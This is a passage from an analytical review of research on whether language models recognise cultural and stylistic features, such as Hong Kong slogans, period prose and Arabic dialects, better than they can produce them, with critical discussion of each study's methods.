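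They tested understanding in two ways. In selective tests, a model did a task such as summarising an article, and then separately picked the right response from a set of candidates. In interrogative tests, it answered questions about a text it had written itself. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years saving money and sketching designs for a house. When asked how many times the architect among them had sketched the house, it answered "once".

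The selective tests covered 13 language datasets, including dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries and common sense. In 10 of them, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 beat people at producing a response but did worse at selecting one, and in seven of those 10, both models did. The gap grew when the wrong candidates were more plausible. On news summaries, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong summaries came from unrelated articles, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors.

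The 19% is less clear evidence of poor understanding than it looks. To make the difficult wrong summaries, West and colleagues swapped up to two names or other details in the article and had GPT-4 summarise the altered version. GPT-4 therefore chose between a human-written reference summary and fluent summaries of its own, and it may have been biased towards its own phrasing. The errors were also factual, so the test provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 could recognise a style.

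West and colleagues found the opposite in another experiment, in which they gave GPT-4 strict writing constraints, such as a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math". The model was often better at judging whether its text met the constraints than at meeting them. They suggest that precise constraints are easy to check and hard to satisfy. This fits the slogan results fairly well, since a slogan has to satisfy several demands at once. But it also means that the direction of the gap depends on the task, and a model may do better at whichever is easier, recognition or production.

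Later models seem to have become better at judging relative to producing. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, gave models 500 difficult exam questions and had them judge one another's answers. As models became more capable, their judging improved faster than their answering. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly and judged about 65% of the answers correctly. These percentages are not comparable, because rejecting every answer would score about 80% if only a fifth of them were right. The faster improvement in judging is better evidence than the size of the gap.

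### Writing in the style of the past

The most relevant later study, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), concerns period style. It asked models to write like people from specific settings between 1831 and 1930, such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s. The benchmark has 866 questions from 187 historical texts, so each answer can be compared with something a person of the time wrote.

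Underwood and colleagues collected the models' weakest answers and showed each one to the model that wrote it, next to the authentic answer. Every reasoning model they tested usually picked the authentic one, with accuracy between 71% and 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. They describe this as at odds with the Generative AI Paradox. They suggest that writing in a past style may be unusually hard to do and easy to criticise, or that reasoning models may have changed the balance between recognition and production.

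The test shows that a model can often identify its own text as the weaker one. This finding is closer to the Hong Kong results than anything in the 2023 study is. But the test used only answers that had already scored badly, so it can't show how well the models recognise period style in general or how they would judge their better work.

These models also seem to fail in the same way as the hypothetical writer that always names the city. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 out of 100 for matching the intended date, according to a program that estimates when a text was written. But it scored only 23.7 on a second program's measure of how closely its writing resembled authentic historical prose. Underwood and colleagues read the answers and found that recent models exaggerate whatever is unusual about old writing. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become excessively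 pious. Such markers are good evidence that a text is old because modern writers rarely use them, but people of the time didn't use them constantly.

Exaggeration is probably not the only reason for the low authenticity score. The second program learned to tell historical texts from model-written ones, and nearly all the models scored poorly on it, which Underwood and colleagues attribute to a style that language models share. The main exception was a version of GPT-4.1 with additional training, which scored 88.4 for authenticity, compared with 11.9 for the ordinary version. The same training lowered its score for filling in missing words and sentences from 65.6 to 38.9, so a model can evidently get much better at sounding authentic while getting worse at fitting a passage's meaning.

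*Chronologic* also casts some doubt on the idea that a model with the right probabilities can write well. Talkie-1930, which was pretrained only on text from before 1931, did best among the open models at giving authentic answers a higher probability than false ones. But when the version trained to follow instructions wrote freely, it scored 32.9 for its longer passages, compared with 71.7 for GPT-5.6, the best commercial model. Talkie is small and struggled to follow the questions, so its weak writing may have little to do with style.

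### Recognising and imitating individual authors

Research on individual authors provides more evidence about style, though it usually tests only one of the two abilities. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) tested recognition in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* and found that GPT-4 could pick a text's author from a list of candidates without special training, more accurately than GPT-3.5 or traditional methods.

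Models can also recognise authors from very little text. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, trained several models to identify which of 27 English-language novelists wrote a sentence of 20 to 50 words. The two best, Meta's Llama-3 8B and Google's Flan-T5 XL, were right more than half the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. They were less accurate on novels not used in this training, but still about 6.5 times better than chance.

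Some of this success came from memory. Before training, Llama-3 8B could already name the author of 33% of the excerpts, including 88% of those by Charles Dickens, probably because it had seen the books in pretraining. Flan-T5 XL could name the author of only one excerpt before training, so it must have learned most of what it used from the training examples. Flan-T5 XL also relied on more than vocabulary. When Hicke and Mimno shuffled the words in each sentence, its accuracy fell below that of a simple program that looks only at which words appear.

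Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested production in *Catch Me If You Can?* by having models imitate the news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs of 400 ordinary people. Each model was given five texts by one person and a summary of a sixth, which kept the content roughly fixed, and had to write the sixth in that person's style. The study then used trained classifiers to check whether the output and the real text appeared to have the same author, and whether the imitated person ranked among the five most likely authors.

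By the same-author test, the models did very well on news and email and badly on blogs. But Wang, Tripto and colleagues also ran four of the models with the summary alone, so that they saw none of the person's writing. The table gives the averages for those four:

| Genre | Same author, no examples | Same author, five examples | In top five, no examples | In top five, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
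| News | 94% | 96% | 86% | 90% |
| Email | 85% | 96% | 28% | 60% |
| Forum posts | 53% | 61% | 19% | 30% |
| Blogs | 9% | 19% | 18% | 40% |

News articles by a model that had never seen the journalist's writing passed the same-author test 94% of the time, even though the model couldn't have been imitating the journalist's style. Journalists tend to cover their own subjects, so the summary alone was enough to identify the author. The five examples added only two percentage points, so the high score for news mostly reflects content. Email is better evidence of imitation, because the examples more than doubled the share of texts that the classifiers traced to the right person.

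The ranking of the genres also depends on the test. Blogs came last by a wide margin on the same-author test but ahead of forum posts on the other test. The models could still improve a lot at informal writing, and showing them up to ten examples made little difference. The study used no large-scale human judgements, so it is unclear how many of these imitations would have convinced a reader who knew the author.

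These studies provide little evidence of a gap because neither tested both recognition and production. Hicke and Mimno gave models thousands of labelled sentences by novelists and tested whether they could identify the writer, while Wang, Tripto and colleagues asked other models to imitate people, mostly not professional authors, from five texts. The good recognition in one study and poor imitation in the other could come from differences in the models, the writers, the amount of training or the scoring. An individual's style is also narrower than a culture's, so a model that can't imitate one blogger might still write like bloggers from the same country in general.

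### What this view predicts

If recognition and production are separate abilities, making a model better at recognising a style should not make it better at writing in that style. A direct test would train a model only to label slogans as Hong Kong or mainland, and compare the slogans it writes before and after training.

The closest experiments train a model's writing to follow its judgements, with mixed results. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues scored Gemma-2-2B on how high the right answers ranked among its possible next words, with 100 as the best score. The training raised the score from 19.4 to 43.1 when the model had to name the category a thing belongs to. On the synonym task, the score rose only from 17.9 to 19.2, and the model became worse at judging synonyms.

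Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues had more success with their correction for frequency. On instruction-following tasks, they measured how reliably Gemma-2-9b gave good responses a higher corrected score than bad ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Training the model to follow its own judgements, along with some labelled examples, raised the result from 78.2 to 85.1. Training on the labelled examples alone lowered it to 74.4, so the judgements seem to have helped. When they left the correction out of training, the result was 78.5, almost the same as with no training.

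These improvements count against a strict version of the view, that nothing a model knows from judging can help it write. They do not yet show better writing, because Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues measured how the model ranked existing responses and did not show an effect on the responses it would give. Their tasks also had right and wrong answers, unlike cultural style.

The slogan example suggests a weaker version of this view, which may be closer to the truth. Knowing the ratios could help a model avoid formal slogans, which are usually from the mainland, and so raise the share of its work that passes. But the model could not learn from the ratios how often to name the city, and if it used its own labels to train itself or filter its drafts, it might name the city more and more. Researchers who counted only passes would record this as an improvement. To find out whether better recognition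 leads to better writing, they would also have to compare how often each type of slogan appears in the model's output and in Hong Kong.

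## The view that recognition is shallow

A model can correctly label a slogan as Hong Kong style because it contains one Cantonese word, without detecting anything else about how the slogan is written. If most correct labels come from cues like this, poor writing is to be expected, because the model has no deeper grasp of the style. On this view, recognition is worse than the scores suggest. If recognition and production were instead separate abilities, a model might recognise a style as well as a native reader and still write badly.

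### The shuffling test

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models in the Hong Kong study. Wang and colleagues recorded its internal activations as it processed real texts from Hong Kong and the mainland, and trained a logistic regression probe to predict each text's region from them. The probe converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. They then shuffled the tokens of each test text, ran it through the model again, and compared the probability of the correct region before and after. Shuffling keeps all the words but destroys the grammar, so a large drop should mean the probe had relied on how the words were put together.

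Many mainland texts dropped from nearly 1 to nearly 0, while most Hong Kong texts stayed close to 1 and some rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model recognises mainland style by its structure and Hong Kong style by a few striking words, and has no genuine understanding of Hong Kong style.

The mainland result does not fully fit this conclusion. The probe has only two labels, so a text that had lost everything marking it as mainland should score near 0.5. A probability near 0 means that the probe confidently classified the scrambled text as Hong Kong, so shuffling pushed texts towards one label as well as removing information. A probe that labelled every scrambled text "Hong Kong" would produce the same results, even if it normally recognised Hong Kong style entirely by structure.

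The probe may classify scrambled text as Hong Kong style because its training data contained none. Real Hong Kong slogans often mix in English and Cantonese, so they look less like standard written Chinese than mainland slogans do, and the probe may have learned to treat any odd-looking Chinese as Hong Kong style. Researchers could test this by shuffling Chinese texts from neither place, such as Singaporean news reports, and checking whether the probe classifies those as Hong Kong style too.

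A partial shuffle would also help. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (Feldman, Barak and Peng, 2026) tested how well two older multilingual models could guess a hidden word in a sentence. Shuffling the whole sentence drove accuracy close to zero in all five languages tested, including Chinese. Shuffling only the content words, and leaving words like "the" and "of" in place, lowered accuracy less, though still a lot. In Chinese sentences, the full shuffle displaced 95% of the words and the partial one 27%. If Hong Kong and mainland labels changed gradually from the partial shuffle to the full one, word order would be a likelier cause than the strangeness of the text.

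It may also be normal for a language model to recognise text after it has been shuffled. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for units inside small Llama and Gemma models that respond mainly to one language. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, the units found using ordinary text and those found using shuffled text often had an overlap above 0.7, where 1 means identical sets. When they rewrote the text in the Latin alphabet instead of shuffling it, the overlap was generally below 0.3. This study concerns whole languages, and the Latin alphabet is a far bigger change than simplified characters. But it suggests that models identify text largely by its characters and words, whatever its origin, so the behaviour of the mainland texts is what needs explaining.

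Another problem is that the test measures only the cues the probe used, and the model may represent others. Training pushes a probe towards whatever separates the two groups most easily. If Cantonese words are enough, the probe can separate the groups without using rhyme or wordplay, even if the activations hold information about both. The experiment also covers only one model and one probe, so it can't show that the larger models rely on the same cues.

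### Whether vocabulary is a shallow cue

Hong Kong style may depend on vocabulary more than mainland style does. Wang and colleagues list the most frequent words in each set of slogans. The Hong Kong list includes the Cantonese for "give", "thing" and "really", while the mainland list includes "technology", "heritage" and "quality". Someone from Hong Kong would use these words as evidence too, and that wouldn't mean they had failed to understand the style.

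Some words are both a surface cue and a real stylistic choice. The Hong Kong title of *King Arthur* means "King Invincible", and "invincible" is one of the most common words in Hong Kong titles. A probe could learn to detect that word, but Hong Kong translators also add words like it to make plain titles more exciting.

The study does not show whether people can recognise the style in shuffled texts, because its human labellers judged only the originals. If they could also pick out shuffled Hong Kong slogans, relying on vocabulary would be a sensible way to recognise the style. It would still be a poor basis for writing, since composing a slogan takes more than a list of Cantonese words. This part of the shallow view holds despite the objections to the shuffling test.

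### The models' mistakes

Wang and colleagues also examined the texts that models mislabelled. Some were too ambiguous for anyone to place. *Mickey 17*, for example, is "Number 17" on the mainland and "Mickey 17" in Hong Kong. The researchers found 17 such film titles, mostly from around 2025, and 30 slogans that would suit either place.

Other mistakes came from a crude rule of thumb that literal titles are from the mainland and free ones are from Hong Kong. *Ready Player One* is "Challenger 1" in Hong Kong, and a model labelled it a mainland title, although it draws on the story instead of translating the English. The Hong Kong title of *Alpha* means "Taming the Wolf", which is not a literal translation. A model called it a creative Hong Kong adaptation when the prompt was in simplified characters, but a literal translation when the prompt was in traditional characters, even though the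 script has no bearing on how literal a title is.

These examples suggest shallow judgement, but the models took the rule from the prompt, which described the two styles in these terms. The mistakes show that the models applied that description badly, but provide little evidence about what they would have relied on without it.

The same problem affects the study's best example of misunderstood humour. The slogan of a 2025 Hong Kong advertisement for an investment fund is a question about how to achieve both growth and protection "between advancing and retreating". Wang and colleagues consider this a typical Hong Kong joke, which applies the language of war to personal finance. Every model labelled it mainland, and Wang and colleagues attribute the error to a stereotype that mainland advertising is abstract and grand. But the prompt described mainland slogans as relatively abstract and fond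 of four-character phrases, and this slogan contains two such phrases. A reader from Hong Kong would presumably have known when to ignore that description, but every model's label was consistent with it.

DeepSeek-V3.2's tendency to insert the name "Hong Kong" in its slogans links recognition and writing more directly. The name is among the most frequent words in real Hong Kong slogans, just as "China" is in mainland ones, so it is a useful cue for labelling a slogan. The model overuses the same cue in writing, as one would expect if it knew the style mainly by its cues. However, Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happened, or whether the other models did it as much.

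### Choosing and explaining answers about Igbo culture

The largest gap between recognising and producing appears in a study of cultural knowledge. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* contains 296 questions about food, festivals, family, funerals, proverbs and etiquette, each in a multiple-choice version and an open version. One is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. In the open version, the model has to explain the answer in two to four sentences without options to choose from.

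A native-speaking linguist rated the open answers of eight models to 59 of the questions. Each model answered every question three times, once entirely in English, once with English instructions and an Igbo question, and once entirely in Igbo, for 177 answers per model. On the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on both measures, with 97.2% and 26.0%. For each of the other six models, at most 4.5% of explanations were fully correct.

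The linguist gave all of GPT-4o mini's answers full marks for fluency and grammar, so poor language skills do not explain its result. Lucky guesses also explain little of it, since a model that knew 82.7% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 87%.

A model can also find the right option by ruling out the others. One question is about a proverb on sharing resources first by extended family and then by nuclear family, and one of its wrong options says that everyone should get a strictly equal share regardless of family. A model could reject this option as a Western idea without knowing the proverb. About a third of the wrong options in the benchmark are Western in this way. Changing the order of the options also significantly lowered accuracy for four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and knowledge of the answers would not explain that drop.

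The 2.3% counts only answers that got the highest of three marks for accuracy, but including partly correct answers would barely narrow the gap. The average marks imply that the linguist gave GPT-4o mini the middle mark only about three times. The other 170 or so answers got zero, which the instructions reserve for answers that are completely wrong, made up or blank.

The bigger uncertainty is whether another rater would have given so many zeros. Only one linguist rated the answers, under instructions to give the lower mark when unsure, and an automated judge gave far higher marks. The linguist also gave every answer the same mark for accuracy as for cultural richness, so the two scales amount to one measurement. The study's justification, that a wrong answer cannot be rich, is reasonable, but a correct answer can still lack cultural detail.

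Even if a second rater agreed with every mark, the result would be about knowledge, not style. Explaining a proverb is also different from using one well, and many people use proverbs they would struggle to explain. Still, the study shows that a model can score very highly on a cultural test with much less knowledge than the score implies, which is the central claim of the shallow view.

### Recipes for other countries

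Recipes are closer to style than factual questions are, because there are many good ways to make Jamaican couscous. In *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026) asked eight models to adapt dishes to other countries and compared the results with human recipes from GlobalFusion, a collection of 500 dishes that the same researchers introduced in *Crossing Boundaries* (2025). For couscous, GlobalFusion has 167 Moroccan recipes and 426 versions from 35 other countries.

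They used five measures of how far the wording of an adapted recipe departs from that of the original dish. They then checked whether the departure grew with the cultural distance between the two countries, based on values, language, religion and geography. In human recipes it generally did, but models matched this pattern on only one measure:

| Measure | What it captures | Link with cultural distance in human recipes | Link in models' recipes |
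|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | Words that appear or disappear | Weakest of the five | As strong or slightly stronger |
| Uniqueness | Departure from the typical original recipe | Present | Much weaker |
| Divergent surprise | Changes in how strongly words go together | Present | Weaker, and reversed in two models |
| New surprise | Combinations of words that the originals lack | One of the two strongest | Reversed |
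| Difference | Share of the original recipes that are far from the new one | One of the two strongest | Reversed, or negligible in Gemma models |

The pattern fits the shallow view rather well. The models behaved like people on newness, which concerns single words, but not on new surprise, which concerns what words occur together. In the study's example, a human version of Jamaican couscous balances Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients, while a model's version uses mostly Jamaican ones and keeps little of the Moroccan dish.

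Some of the mismatch may come from how the recipes were generated and measured. The measure called "difference" can't go above 1, and the two Qwen models averaged more than 0.99. Their wording was so unlike that of the human recipes, whatever the country, that the measure had almost no room to rise with cultural distance. The models also ran with a setting that made them avoid repeating words. Recipes naturally repeat the names of ingredients, so this setting may have made the models' wording more unusual.

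Carichon and colleagues also found that models often failed to link their adaptations to the right countries. When the prompt named no country, 25% to 50% of the countries in the models' recipe titles were wrong. When it did name one, 15% to 40% were still wrong. Models often replaced Tunisia with Morocco, and Spain with Italy or Mexico. The models wrote these titles themselves, so the errors are failures of production. The study didn't test whether models could label human recipes, so it can't show whether they were better at recognition than production.

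The human recipes are an imperfect standard too. GlobalFusion identifies a recipe's country by its title, and all the recipes are in English, so a "Jamaican couscous" may be an American cook's idea of Jamaican food. The models failed to adapt dishes the way these cooks do, which may not be how a cook in Jamaica would.

### Evidence of deeper knowledge

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) suggests that shallow recognition is mainly a problem of weaker models. It tested 18 open models on the figures who fill 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten mythologies. In the first test, a probe had to predict the culture from the model's activations for a sentence that named the figure and the role but not the culture. In the second, the model had to choose the right figure from the ten that fill the same role. In the third, it had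 to name the figure without any options.

The probe was right 79% of the time on average, while the models chose the correct answer 67% of the time and supplied the right name 26% of the time. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on the first two tasks. This looks like strong evidence that models encode more than they produce, and Chelombitko and colleagues interpret it that way.

But the spelling of a name is also a surface cue. A simple classifier that saw only the letters of each name identified the culture 60% of the time. Spelling could also help a model choose among ten gods, since someone who knows nothing about Finnish mythology might still pick the name that looks Finnish. The average score of 67% is not much higher than the classifier's 60%, although the two tasks are not quite the same.

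The strongest models, the two largest Gemma 4 models and two Qwen 3.6 models, chose the right figure 93% to 96% of the time, far too often for spelling to explain. They still supplied the right name only 35% to 43% of the time, so shallow recognition can't be the main cause of the gap in these models. The same may not hold for slogans, because a god's name is a fact and not a style, but the result is a reason for caution about extending conclusions about Qwen3-8B to much stronger models.

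### What should happen without the cues

If models recognise a style only by surface cues, they should recognise it no better than they produce it once those cues are removed. Qwen2.5-32B recognised 75.1% of real Hong Kong slogans, while 48.9% of the slogans it wrote passed as Hong Kong ones. Removing Cantonese words, English words and place names should then lower its recognition to about 50%, the same as guessing.

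Film titles already provide a rough check, because many contain no obvious cue. Models recognised titles less well than slogans, as the shallow view would suggest, but wrote them better. A model that relied only on surface cues should have struggled both to recognise titles and to write them, so the shallow view explains the slogan results much more easily than the title results.

Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, had five models write stories on 125 topics for children of 193 nationalities. They trained a classifier to identify the nationality from the story, and it scored 0.968 out of 1 on GPT-4o mini's stories. They then hid the words most closely associated with each nationality. Once they had hidden the top 11%, the classifier did no better than guessing. For the other models, the figure was between 9% and 17%. Hiding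 the same number of random words lowered the score less, so missing words alone do not explain the drop.

With these words hidden, the stories were often much alike. The phrase "there lived a young boy named", followed by a hidden name, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. Other stories had a child who loved to play a hidden sport, which was baseball for America and cricket for India. Stories for the same nationality were still slightly more similar to each other than to the rest, so hiding the words did not remove every trace of nationality.

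This is good evidence that models write with surface cues, but weaker evidence about recognition. Bhatt and colleagues did not test human stories, whose culture might also be hard to identify without names, foods and sports. Their classifier was not trained on stories with hidden words, so, like the probe in the shuffling test, it was tested on an unfamiliar kind of text. A tenth of the vocabulary is also a lot of words, some of which may have reflected style.

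Recognition fell a long way but did not disappear when researchers removed cues in steps. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,562 cultural references, such as apple pie and the Moon Festival, from stories and news reports that models had written in English, French and Chinese. A probe identified the original language 99.1% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 72.1% after the text was translated into English, and to 55.8% after names were also hidden, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The remaining signal was probably content more than style, since a reader can associate the Moon Festival with China in any language.

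Researchers also can't easily tell when they have removed every cue. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues removed characters' names and explicitly gendered words from stories, and had a probe predict the main character's gender. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.999 to 0.634 in English but only from 0.998 to 0.994 in French. French marks gender in the endings of many other words, which the researchers had left in place. A model that still recognised Hong Kong slogans without their Cantonese words might be using a cue that nobody had thought to remove.

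Removing too much from the slogans would be just as misleading. When Zheng and colleagues rewrote Hong Kong expressions in formal standard Chinese, they may have removed the style along with the local words. A fair test would need people from Hong Kong to confirm that the altered slogans still sounded like Hong Kong slogans. If they could recognise the style but the model could not, the model's earlier success would have depended on the removed cues.

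## The view that models can produce the style but do not do so by default

When a user asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers "orange", but when the user asks about pumpkins in Japan, it answers "green", the usual colour there. The model has the Japanese fact but doesn't use it until the question mentions Japan. This example comes from *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025). Cultural style may work the same way, in that a model may be able to write in a style but do so only when something in the request calls for it.

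This view has two versions. A model may fail to connect what it knows about a culture to its writing, or post-training may have taught it to prefer a different way of writing. In both cases the model could use its knowledge, so the problem should be much easier to fix than if it knew only surface cues. Most of the evidence concerns units of measurement, cultural facts and Arabic dialects, and only the dialect work is close to style.

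### Knowing a user's country and answering in local units

The clearest demonstration is a June 2026 experiment by Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. They built 4,992 short conversations between a chatbot and users from ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. Each conversation ends with a question about a picture. In 3,672 of them, the question is about a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, so the user's country determines the right unit or currency.

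Each conversation has six versions, which reveal more and more about the user. In one conversation, a customer needs help with a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. The version that reveals the least contains only the final question, "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" In fuller versions, the customer gives a name and then a phone number, such as Antoine and 06 12 34 56 78 for France, or James and (302) 555-0182 for the US. In the most explicit version, the customer names the country.

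The models did two separate tasks. They had to say which country the user came from, and they had to answer the question with a number and a unit, of which only the unit counted. Miao and colleagues express the ideal relationship between the tasks with a formula:

P(y|X) = Σ P(y|X,B) × P(B|X), summed over every possible country B

Here X is the conversation and y is an answer. The formula says to work out the right answer for each country the user might come from, and to weight it by how likely that country is. Suppose that a name and phone number make a user 90% likely to be French and 10% likely to be American. A French user needs Celsius and an American needs Fahrenheit, so:

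P(Celsius|X) = (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9

The models in this experiment always gave their most likely answer, so a consistent model would choose Celsius every time. A model that identifies the user as French, knows that France uses Celsius, and still answers in Fahrenheit has both pieces of knowledge on the right-hand side of the formula but has not combined them.

With no cues about the country, the models almost never named the right one, and they chose the right unit about 30% to 60% of the time. One cue raised their accuracy on the country to about 80%, while their choice of unit improved much more slowly. With two cues, they identified the country almost perfectly, but their choice of unit was still less accurate. When the user stated the country, the gap narrowed for every model family except Llama, which seemed unable to link countries to units at all.

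A unit score in the seventies does not show that a chatbot is adapting to the user's background. Most of the ten countries use the metric system, so a chatbot that gave every user metric units and US dollars would be right about 74% of the time. By contrast, a chatbot could not get 80% of the countries right by repeating one answer.

The prompt had already told the models to suit their answers to the user's preferences and cultural background, so a general instruction to adapt was not enough. The models did much better when told to work out the user's background before answering. The best models then chose the right unit at least as often as they had named the right country. (They could do better on units because a model that mistakes a French user for a Brazilian will still choose Celsius.) Letting the models reason without this guidance also helped, but less.

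Small models gained less from the instruction. Miao and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning by keyword for an explicit link from the user's country to the choice of unit. They found this link in 93% of cases for the largest Gemma 4 model and 3% for the smallest, and in 97% for the 32B Qwen model and 71% for the 8B one. The search will have missed some links, but not enough to explain the gap between the Gemma models. Small models seem to have trouble carrying out the steps even when the prompt lists them.

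People could do the task, so the cues were not too obscure. Miao and colleagues recruited people who had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the past 15 years and asked them to answer as the chatbot. The participants chose the right unit 91.2% of the time. To catch anyone who gave the same units regardless of the cues, the researchers mixed in conversations with American users, where participants were right 75.0% of the time. Both figures exclude people who misunderstood the task or got most of their answers wrong, so an average person would probably do somewhat worse.

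Models also make this mistake when the user writes in another language. In a small follow-up, Miao and colleagues translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. The larger Qwen model easily identified the country from the language, but it still gave 29% of the prices in dollars when it had no other cue, and 5% when it had two more.

### Stating the country and leaving it to the language

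Veselovsky and colleagues had already studied this kind of failure in April 2025. They named it the explicit–implicit localisation gap: the difference between how often a model gives the locally right answer when the prompt states the country and how often it does so when only the language suggests one. They varied the language of the question and the presence of a country separately, which gives four kinds of prompt:

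| | Country not stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | Question in English | "I live in Turkey", then the question, in English |
| Local language | The same question in Turkish | The same statement and question in Turkish |

The gap is a model's score when the prompt is in English and names the country, minus its score when the prompt is in the local language and doesn't name the country. The study covered seven models and five languages: English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question offered two answers, one American and one local. For example, a model had to complete "A common name here is" with either George or Sergey.

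The gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 points for Aya-8b in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in the 9B version of Gemma 2 to 22 in the 27B version, and from 37 points in the 8B version of Llama 3.1 to 20 in the 70B version. Adding a single word from the culture, such as the name of a dish or a city, greatly reduced the gap. If one word is enough for a model to give the right answer, the information must already have been in the model.

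The results for Gemma-2-9B show that the gap depends heavily on the kind of question:

| Questions about | Local answer chosen, country not stated | Local answer chosen, country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6% | 100.0% |
| First names | 60.7% | 90.9% |
| Culture, written by OpenAI's o1-preview | 55.7% | 78.6% |
| Culture, from an existing benchmark | 75.2% | 86.0% |

When the country wasn't specified, the model chose American cities slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. It chose the local cities every time once the country was specified, so it could evidently identify them.

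Some of the gap between what models can produce and what they produce by default comes from ambiguous questions. A question about "a common name here" has no definite answer unless the reader knows where "here" is, and someone who writes in French may live in Montreal or Dakar. When the prompt gave no country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, which seems reasonable. The same problem affected English. Gemma-2-9B gave the American answer to English questions 59.9% of the time when the prompt named no country, compared with 89.5% when it mentioned the United States.

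The definition also compares English prompts with prompts in another language, so two things change at once. Part of the 68-point gap in Bengali may come from Aya-8b's weaker understanding of Bengali. The models always chose between two given answers, so the study shows how a request affects a model's choices, but not how it affects a whole piece of writing.

### Reluctance to write in Arabic dialects

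*AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, December 2024), a study of Arabic dialects, makes the earliest detailed case for this view on a subject close to style. Arabic speakers grow up with a regional dialect and later learn Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The dialects differ a great deal, and Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian. Robinson and colleagues tested nine models on the dialects of eight countries and concluded that models understand dialect better than they produce it. They attributed this gap to the models' tendency not to use dialect, rather than to poor fluency in it.

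One of the researchers had encountered this behaviour while chatting with GPT-4o in Egyptian Arabic. The researcher asked it several times to use the dialect. In its fifth reply, GPT-4o proposed continuing the conversation in Egyptian, but wrote the proposal entirely in standard Arabic. It produced a satisfactory Egyptian reply only on its seventh attempt, 14 turns into the conversation.

Robinson and colleagues used two programs to measure this in thousands of replies. One rates how dialectal a text is, from 0 for pure standard Arabic to 1 for pure dialect, and the other estimates the probability that the text comes from the right country. They multiplied the two numbers to get the final score. A reply with a dialect rating of 0.8 and a 50% probability of being Egyptian would score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

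When the prompt was in a dialect, almost all the scores were below 50%. When an English prompt asked for a particular dialect, only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and only for half of the dialects. The correlation between the final scores and the dialect ratings was 0.99 for English prompts and 0.91 for dialect prompts. Models therefore failed mainly by answering in standard Arabic, and much less often by choosing the wrong dialect.

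The evidence that understanding was better came partly from translation, where models scored higher from dialect into English than from English into dialect. But these scores compare each translation with a reference version, and the dialects have no standard spelling, so a good translation into dialect may match its reference poorly. Human ratings are more convincing. Two speakers of Egyptian Arabic and one of Syrian Arabic judged the output of GPT-4o and Cohere's Command-R+. They found that it was fluent and did what the prompt asked, but was mostly not in the right dialect.

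Replies that used more dialect were no less fluent than the others, which is the main reason to think that models can write in dialect but do not do so by default. However, models may have used dialect mostly where it was easy. If so, the fluency of those replies would not show that the models could also have written the rest in dialect.

Post-training may have contributed to the reluctance. Robinson and colleagues note that the human-written answers used in post-training are usually in standard Arabic, often with an official tone. They also tested base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. Cohere's two base models scored higher on dialect prompts than their post-trained versions, but were worse at following instructions. Both versions of Llama 3.1 were among the best, so post-training does not always have this effect. People also rated the Command-R+ base model higher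 for dialect than its post-trained version, but partly because the base model copied from prompts already in dialect.

Command-R+ scored higher for every task and genre when Robinson and colleagues put five example exchanges in the prompt. Five exchanges are far too few to teach a dialect, so they presumably brought out an ability the model already had. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) reports a similar effect from changing models' activations directly. Adding a steering vector, a direction that pushes the output towards a chosen trait, made the models' Arabic more authentically dialectal and left its fluency largely intact.

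### Arabic dialects in newer models

The strongest models now seem to write in dialect when a prompt asks for it, but they don't always produce the right one. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,471 dialogues about daily life in 13 countries, each in both standard Arabic and the local dialect. When GPT-5 translated the standard dialogues into dialect, its output had an average dialect rating of 0.61, the same as the human versions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.67, so neither model was reverting to standard Arabic.

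Both models also did very well at picking the culturally appropriate reply from three options, scoring 94.8% (GPT-5) and 93.9% (Gemini) when the dialogue was in dialect. But when they had to continue a dialogue in the dialect of a named country, a program that identifies languages assigned only 45.4% of GPT-5's replies and 50.5% of Gemini's to the right dialect.

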